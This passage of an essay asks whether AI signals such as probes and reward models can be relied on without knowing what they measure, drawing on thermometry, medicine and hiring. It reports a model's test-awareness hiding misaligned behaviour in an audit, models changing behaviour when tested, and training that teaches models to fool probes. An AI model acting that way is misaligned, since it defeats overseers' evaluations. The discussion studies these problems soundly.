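3. Only knowing what the signal measures can tell anyone whether it will still predict the outcome there.
4. Predictive evidence alone therefore doesn't justify relying on the signal there.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has a similar worry about whole models. He argues that because nobody understands their internal mechanisms, nobody can meaningfully predict unintended harmful behaviour, and developers struggle to rule it out. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that safety requires understanding how a trained system works as a whole. The numbered argument requires less understanding. The makers of a linear probe may not know whether it responds to truth or to obedience, even though its arithmetic is easy to follow. They would have to find out which,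 but they wouldn't have to explain the rest of the model.

### What past predictions cover

A signal can have an accurate record and still fail when something outside the record changes. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, give the standard formula for one way this can happen. Suppose an outcome depends on the signal and on another factor that nobody recorded:

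outcome = constant + (a × signal) + (b × other factor) + error

An analyst who compares only the signal with the outcome will find this slope:

observed slope = a + b × (covariance of signal and other factor / variance of signal)

The ratio in brackets is how much the other factor tends to rise when the signal rises by one point. In the crossword example, the other factor might be how well suppliers train their chatbots for customer service. If a is 0.1, b is 0.5 and the ratio is 0.8, each extra quiz point goes with 0.5 more resolved requests an hour. If careless suppliers then start drilling their chatbots in crosswords and the ratio falls to 0.1, each extra point goes with only 0.15 more requests an hour, so the company's old forecasts overstate the benefit more than threefold.

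The company wouldn't have foreseen the problem from data on more chatbots from the old market. Mukundan and colleagues point out that if two explanations imply the same observations, more observations of the same kind can't show which is right. Their example is an epidemic, where recorded cases depend on both the number of infections and the share that doctors detect. A thousand recorded cases could mean 2,000 infections with half detected, or 10,000 with a tenth detected. Either explanation works for forecasting next week's count if nothing changes. If officials expand testing until they find 60% of infections, they will record 1,200 cases under the first explanation and 6,000 under the second.

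Random sampling makes prediction possible without treating every new case as a new condition. A company that checks a random 500 of this month's requests can estimate how well its signal works on the rest, whatever the signal measures. Prediction is harder when the new cases come from a different source, and with chatbots the source is often unclear. Mukundan and colleagues note that what a user types next depends on the model's last reply, the design of the interface and the user's own choices. An average score on a fixed set of questions therefore guarantees little about open-ended conversations.

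### How often AI systems leave the tested conditions

Some systems, such as a model that reads one company's invoices in one format, are used mostly in conditions similar to those they were tested in. Mukundan and colleagues accept that developers may be able to describe such a bounded workflow well enough to justify statistical claims about it.

Mukundan and colleagues cite a 2026 study of general-purpose chatbots by Bean, Payne and others, in which 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios. Those who had help from a language model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than those who used their usual resources, although the models did well when researchers tested them alone. Users left out information, models misinterpreted them, and users didn't always follow good advice, none of which the tests of the models alone had covered.

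Training takes a model into new conditions almost by definition, since it aims to produce behaviour the original model rarely showed. The premise about new conditions therefore holds for most training and much ordinary use, but it is no reason to distrust a well-tested signal in a narrow, stable task.

### Other ways to learn whether a signal will keep working

The third premise is the weakest, because developers can sometimes learn whether a signal still works without knowing what it measures. The simplest way is to recheck it. For example, a developer training against a reward model could have people grade a few hundred answers after each stage and stop near the peak in quality that Gao and colleagues found, without knowing what the reward model responds to.

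Repeated checking works only when people can record the outcome soon and tolerate the mistakes. It is also a poor way to rule out rare disasters. If a developer checks 300 random answers and finds no failures, the failure rate could still be about 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 checks without a failure. If the failure is deception, people may not recognise it when they check.

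Developers can also vary the conditions on purpose. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka treat extrapolation as a separate inference that needs its own evidence, including robust performance across related problems and datasets. If a signal that detects pneumonia in X-rays works in ten hospitals with different patients and equipment, that is decent evidence that it will work in an eleventh. A thousand more X-rays from one of the ten would add little, since the signal might depend on something peculiar to that hospital. Mukundan and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Zech and others that found signs of this kind of dependence. Someone still has to decide which conditions to vary. If all ten hospitals used the same make of scanner, their results would be weak evidence about how the signal would perform at a hospital with another make.

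These tests often produce partial knowledge, which may be all a user needs. An employer who hires packers by arm length needs to know that long arms stop helping when the seats move, but doesn't need a theory of packing. A team can learn that a lie detector's output doesn't depend on whether the model is following instructions, without showing that the detector measures truth. That would remove one danger of using it on a model that has to follow strict formats.

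A team may not have to rule out every rival explanation. Mukundan and colleagues suggest asking whether the same action would be justified under each credible one. Suppose a high reading could mean a false answer, unusual wording or a disobeyed instruction. Labelling the answer as needing a check would do little harm in all three cases, but deleting it automatically would be a mistake in two of them. This approach covers only the explanations somebody has thought of, and the stress test of lie detectors suggested that there are others.

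Knowing what a signal measures isn't always enough. The doctors in the CAST trial knew they were counting extra heartbeats, but they also needed to know how those heartbeats, the drugs and sudden death affected one another.

The third premise is therefore false as stated, but a weaker version is more defensible. People need some reason to expect a signal to keep working in new conditions, and when they can't check the outcome, knowing what the signal responds to is one of the few reasons available. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes a compatible view, on which scientists can establish that an opaque model is reliable without understanding its inner workings. On that view, the difficulty is in showing that the model's results carry over to what they want to study.

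An interpretation also helps when a predictor fails. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) draws on the philosopher Mario Bunge, who argued that a theory relating only inputs to outputs has no "conceptual handles" to question or prove wrong. When such a predictor fails, its makers can retrain it, but they have no hypothesis to correct. If the company had proposed that its quiz measures vocabulary, a failed forecast would at least give it a reason to test vocabulary.

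### Thermometers before a theory of temperature

People made good thermometers long before they had a sound theory of temperature, as Hasok Chang recounts in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). In 1693, the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman marked degrees by his own standard, according to NYU lecture notes on the book. Makers needed fixed points, meaning events that always happen at the same temperature.

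Even the boiling point of water varied. Granados Mateo writes in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that the best thermometers of the 1770s differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the temperature at which water boiled. The Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, which then reached 112.2°C before boiling explosively. Scientists eventually used steam at standard pressure as a steadier reference.

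Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water all read 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, but they disagreed in between. When the mercury thermometer read 50, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one 26. To choose among them, scientists needed to know how each liquid expands with temperature, and they couldn't measure that without a thermometer they already trusted.

De Luc tried to avoid this circularity by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating the temperature of the mixture. When the calculated temperature was 40 degrees, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so he favoured mercury. But the calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree. The chemist John Dalton disputed this assumption, and their theories of heat couldn't settle the disagreement.

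In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault used a more modest test, checking whether thermometers of one type still agreed when he varied how he built them. In his results, which the NYU notes reproduce, when an air thermometer read 350 degrees, one mercury thermometer read 360.5 and another, made with different glass, read 354.0. Air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other. The test needed almost no theory of heat, only the assumption that an object has one temperature at a time.

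Regnault hadn't proved that air thermometers were right, since instruments can agree and all be wrong. Later scientists gained confidence in them by connecting them with other methods and with Lord Kelvin's theory of absolute temperature. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. As The HPS Podcast summarises it, researchers start from an imperfect position and use their results to correct it.

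Extrapolation remained difficult. Regnault's comparisons reached only about 340°C, far below the heat of a pottery kiln. The potter Josiah Wedgwood had measured kiln temperatures by how much pieces of clay shrank, but critics preferred other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. In the NYU notes, Chang concludes that the critics' standards were as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other.

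Developers can copy some of these checks. They have fixed points for truth, such as 7 + 6 = 13, but very few agreed examples of deception. They can also run Regnault's test by building the same kind of probe from different examples and comparing the readings. If the readings differ widely, that would be a good reason to stop using the probe. Agreement would prove less, because eight of the nine earlier versions in the obedience test agreed in preferring the wrong answers. It would mean more if it came from very different methods, such as a probe, the model's written reasoning and its behaviour when it has no reason to suspect a test. Thermometry had this kind of agreement in the 19th century, when an air thermometer, a thermocouple and several alcohol thermometers all put the freezing point of mercury near −40°C.

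Thermometry had other advantages that are harder to copy. Mercury freezes at the same temperature whether or not anyone is measuring it, whereas a model may change its behaviour when it detects a test, and training against a probe may teach it to produce good readings. Scientists also had more than a century to correct their instruments, while developers replace their models every few months. And although nobody understood temperature, thermometer makers did have an interpretation of their readings, because they assumed that their instruments all measured the same thing. The history is good evidence that people can use a signal while they are still learning what it means, but it gives much less support to training a model on one.

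### Medicines with unknown mechanisms

The philosopher Alex John London defended the use of unexplained tools in a 2019 article on medical AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood remains uncertain. London adds that plausible theories have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until trials disproved this. Researchers stopped a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A early because the people taking them had higher rates of cancer and death. London concludes that where causes are poorly understood, careful testing of results should come before explanation.

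London would not trust a model on the strength of a high AUROC alone, and wants regulators to limit each system to tasks for which it has been tested on several datasets. London also wants hospitals to compare a system with ordinary care before adopting it, in a trial that measures outcomes patients care about, and to keep auditing it afterwards.

Doctors trust aspirin because of what happens when people take it. The equivalent evidence for a score would come from a trial of the decisions people make with it, and few AI signals have such evidence. Even a trial covers only what it measured. Mukundan and colleagues describe an evaluation of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits, where 42% of the summaries contained invented information and 47% left out something clinically relevant. The average potential harm was low, but a trial that measured only time saved would have missed these errors.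 If doctors corrected such errors during a trial, its results would support using the model with those doctors, but not on its own.

The comparison with drugs also fails when a company updates its model. A chemist can confirm that a new batch of aspirin is the same substance as the old one, but an updated model may need a new trial.

London's own discussion of pneumonia suggests that people need some understanding of what a signal means. A neural network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The prediction was accurate because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. London argues that it was correct for risk under standard care, and that people should use the model only for decisions it has been tested on. But someone had to know that the score meant risk under standard care to see that it couldn't identify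 patients who would be safe at home. London argues convincingly that doctors needn't know how a tool works, but much less convincingly that they can ignore what its output refers to.

Later writers have taken positions between requiring full explanations and requiring none. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, finds the case against opaque systems compelling for those that act autonomously, but not for all medical AI that lacks explanations. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve the combined accuracy of doctors and AI and help doctors justify their decisions.

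### Pragmatic interpretability and the cost of validation

Researchers who study the internals of language models have had a similar argument. For years, many hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that its team had given up this aim and now judges a tool by its results on a proxy task, a measurable test that stands in for a goal such as detecting deception in future models.

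Its experience with sparse autoencoders shows why. These tools break a model's activations into parts that are easier to interpret, and the team spent much of 2024 improving them. It measured progress mainly by how accurately the parts reproduced the original activations, but nobody knew how accurate they had to be to be useful. The team had predicted that probes built on these parts would carry over to new data better than ordinary probes, but when it tried them on practical tasks, they mostly didn't. It learned more from this failure than from months of improving accuracy.

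The team's favourite example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. Researchers made a steering vector for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found that the 0% was misleading, even though their understanding of the model was very incomplete.

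The 8% is harder to interpret. Google DeepMind notes that the vector might also contain something related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The team doubts this happened but thinks it is important to check. The researchers could show that subtracting the vector changed the score without knowing exactly what the vector represented, but they needed to know more about it before treating 8% as the model's real rate.

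Google DeepMind also warns that a proxy task can mislead. A lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. The team advises researchers to keep looking for how their task might differ from the real goal. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh fears that researchers will stop distinguishing a better score from a better understanding of the model, because the score is easier to show.

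Gerard Boxo objects more specifically in *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* that researchers who skip understanding when they build a tool have to make up for it when they validate the tool. Boxo's example is deception probes, which are easy to train but hard to test. Boxo agrees with Smith and colleagues that answers are hard to label as deceptive or honest without knowing the model's internal state. If researchers prompt the model to deceive, the probe may detect the prompting rather than the deception. If they train a test model to deceive, they have to show that it misbehaves for the intended reason.

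They also need to know how honest models score. Suppose honest models average 0.30 on a probe, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a suspect model scores 0.42, which is 2.4 standard deviations above average. If the suspect model writes longer answers, and length alone adds 0.10 to its score, the remaining difference is only 0.4 standard deviations. Boxo mentions that differences in length, style and language could confuse such comparisons.

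Boxo accepts probes for detecting jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, because people can judge the result from the text. Boxo also thinks that extensive tests of behaviour may be enough for deception. One commenter replied that a mechanistic audit would have to produce evidence from behaviour anyway, and that developers can use probes to block the riskiest actions without either kind of research. This is a good argument for using probes as an extra safeguard that is easy to add, but it doesn't support treating a low reading as proof that a model is honest, which is the use Boxo's objection applies to most strongly.

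In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao defends the older aim of full mechanistic understanding, arguing that it would make it much easier to find out what is happening when several hypotheses are hard to tell apart. For example, an honest model and a carefully deceptive one may give the same answers. However, nobody has understood a leading model that thoroughly, and *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* recommends interpretability as one safeguard among several.

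*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes training a separate AI assistant to understand a model, and testing its understanding by whether it can predict the model's behaviour or the effects of changing the model's activations. Predicting the effects of these changes is a harder test than predicting ordinary answers, because an assistant that has learned only correlations will often be wrong when researchers change one of the correlated variables. This approach would make prediction and understanding less distinct, since the assistant would be credited with understanding the model only if it could predict cases it hadn't seen.

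### What institutions owe the people they score

Even if a signal were certain to keep predicting well, someone who was denied a job because of it could object to how the employer interpreted it. Mukundan and colleagues imagine an employer whose model predicts which applicants will stay for at least a year. Managers call a low score a sign of poor diligence, and the employer wants to reject low scorers automatically.

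The employer is predicting who will leave, judging those people to be less diligent, and claiming that rejecting them will improve recruitment. Accurate predictions support only the first of these, and only for people like those the company hired in the past. People also leave because of bad working conditions or better offers, so a prediction that someone will leave is weak evidence of how diligent they are. And if the company's working conditions are driving people away, rejecting likely leavers might not help.

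Mukundan and colleagues argue that institutions have a duty to justify such claims. They start from *Puttaswamy*, a 2017 judgment in which the Supreme Court of India recognised privacy as a fundamental right and connected it with dignity and autonomy. A right to correct the record wouldn't help an applicant who agrees that the employer's record of past jobs is accurate but disputes that it shows a lack of integrity. Mukundan and colleagues therefore propose extending the judgment's protection to what institutions infer from personal information.

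One proposal is for institutions to prepare a "Validity Case" for each important claim. It would state the claim, the evidence, the rival explanations, the people the claim applies to and the decisions it can support. It would also name someone with the power to suspend the system. In a hiring example, an assessor should make the employer withdraw its statement about diligence, including from its guidance to managers. The employer couldn't reject people automatically until it had evidence about the actual applicants and the effects of the policy. An applicant could point to a career break or a change in circumstances without having to disprove a hidden trait.

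Publishing the model's code would not satisfy this duty. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* mentions COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, as a system that outsiders can't inspect because a company owns it, although its documentation suggests it isn't too complex to understand. If the company published the formula, defendants could check the arithmetic but still wouldn't know whether a high score means that someone is dangerous or that police tend to arrest people like them.

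Under the proposal, an employer could rely on the forecast alone, without naming a psychological trait, if it defined "staying", distinguished resignations from dismissals, showed that the forecast applied to the current applicants and explained why likely length of service was an acceptable reason to refuse someone a job. These conditions require more than a good correlation. Unlike the US *Uniform Guidelines*, the proposal would also cover tests with no adverse impact.

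Employers might avoid the work by going back to interviews, which may predict worse and be just as hard to justify. Mukundan and colleagues say that human procedures need equivalent scrutiny, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested whether their framework leads to consistent decisions or better treatment. Their appeal to individual dignity also makes it difficult to decide when evidence about a group may be used to judge one person. Car insurers charge young drivers more because of other young drivers' accidents, and many people accept this. Mukundan and colleagues allow institutions to use evidence about groups, but ask for stronger justification when the consequences are more serious.

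The company with the crossword quiz doesn't owe a chatbot an explanation for rejecting it. If the company gave the same quiz to people applying for customer-service jobs, it would owe those it rejected evidence that the quiz works for applicants like them and a reason for basing the hiring decision on their scores.
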